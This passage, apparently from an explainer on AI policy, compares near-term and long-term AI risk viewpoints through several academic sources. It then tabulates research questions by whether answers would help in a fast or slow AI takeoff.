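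Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of how the labels lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't assume it will come soon. The real disagreement was over whether work on the problem could be important and useful today. Someone can believe superintelligence is fifty years away and still think some preparation has to start now.

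Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that beliefs about speed affect priorities. Someone who expects very fast or sudden progress within a few years will find preparation for advanced AI much more urgent than someone who expects slow progress, which would leave time to solve today's problems first. But solving today's problems first assumes that they are separate from the problems of advanced AI. If a city lets the police build a face-recognition network without outside checks, a future government with far more capable AI could inherit both the cameras and the lack of checks.

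In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that the near-term and long-term camps should cooperate. Policies, research directions and partnerships established now could greatly affect the long term, they argue, so the long-term camp should pay attention to them, and the near-term camp could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans. This is convincing where both camps need the same institution. A regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will have trained inspectors, legal powers and some experience of companies that hide things, which would help it inspect a more dangerous system.

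The overlap is only partial, though. Learning to correct a biased loan program doesn't show anyone how to stop a general from using loyal robots to seize power. Money and public attention are also limited, and a parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing on human extinction can't spend it on welfare fraud software that has wrongly accused thousands of families. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets an outsized share of the debate while highly capable models already urgently need rules. This objection is about proportion, and people who expect a fast takeoff could accept part of it.

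Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. For example, a technology company may talk about distant dangers to distract lawmakers from its present conduct, but that motive doesn't make the dangers less likely. Similarly, a researcher's dislike of speculation isn't evidence that a speculative risk is small.

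Prunkl and Whittlestone think the division into camps has drawn attention away from the period in between. They suggest asking what particular industries might look like in five to ten years if current trends continued. Collingridge's objection applies less to this research than to predictions about the distant future, and the research covers a longer period than a study of this year's products. That period also includes the years in which either a fast or a slow takeoff could begin.

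### Questions to study now

Researchers can decide question by question what to study in advance, without joining either camp. The table sorts some example questions by whether an answer would be useful in a fast takeoff, a slow one, both or neither. The placements are judgements, and new evidence could change them.

| Research question | Where an answer would be useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may give orders to a company's most capable AI, and who can overrule them? | Both | Someone will hold this power from the first day |
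| How could a state pay households if wages fell sharply? | Both | The payment system takes years to build, however quickly wages fall |
| Which facts about AI-run research must companies report? | Both | The reports would show how fast takeoff was going |
| What would count as harming a digital mind? | Both | Companies could copy or delete such minds at any speed |
| When may a government halt automated research, and when must that power lapse? | Mainly fast | A parliament would have no time to debate it during the takeoff |
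| Which limits should take effect without waiting for a person? | Mainly fast | People might react too late |
| How can firms train senior staff if AI does the junior work? | Mainly slow | It matters only if firms still need senior staff in ten years |
| How should schools change what they teach? | Mainly slow | A child who starts school now may not leave for 13 years |
| In what order will 500 named occupations disappear by 2045? | Neither | Forecasts this detailed will soon be out of date |
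| What is the best rate for a tax on AI companies in 2045? | Neither | Nobody knows what those companies will earn or own |

The question about training senior staff shows how an observation could change the agenda. If AI took over senior work within three years, firms would no longer need a new way to train lawyers or engineers. But the shortage of senior staff would grow each year that firms hired too few beginners if AI still couldn't do senior work. Researchers can start without predicting which will happen, check each year whether AI is getting better at the work of people with ten years' experience, and stop if the question no longer matters.

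Questions that would be useful in neither a fast nor a slow takeoff often sound the most practical, because they ask for an exact answer. One example is what the right tax rate will be in 2045, since no decision in 2026 depends on it. An economist interested in taxation could instead work out how a tax office would assess a company that employs almost nobody and can move its computing to another country overnight. A government would face that problem at any tax rate.
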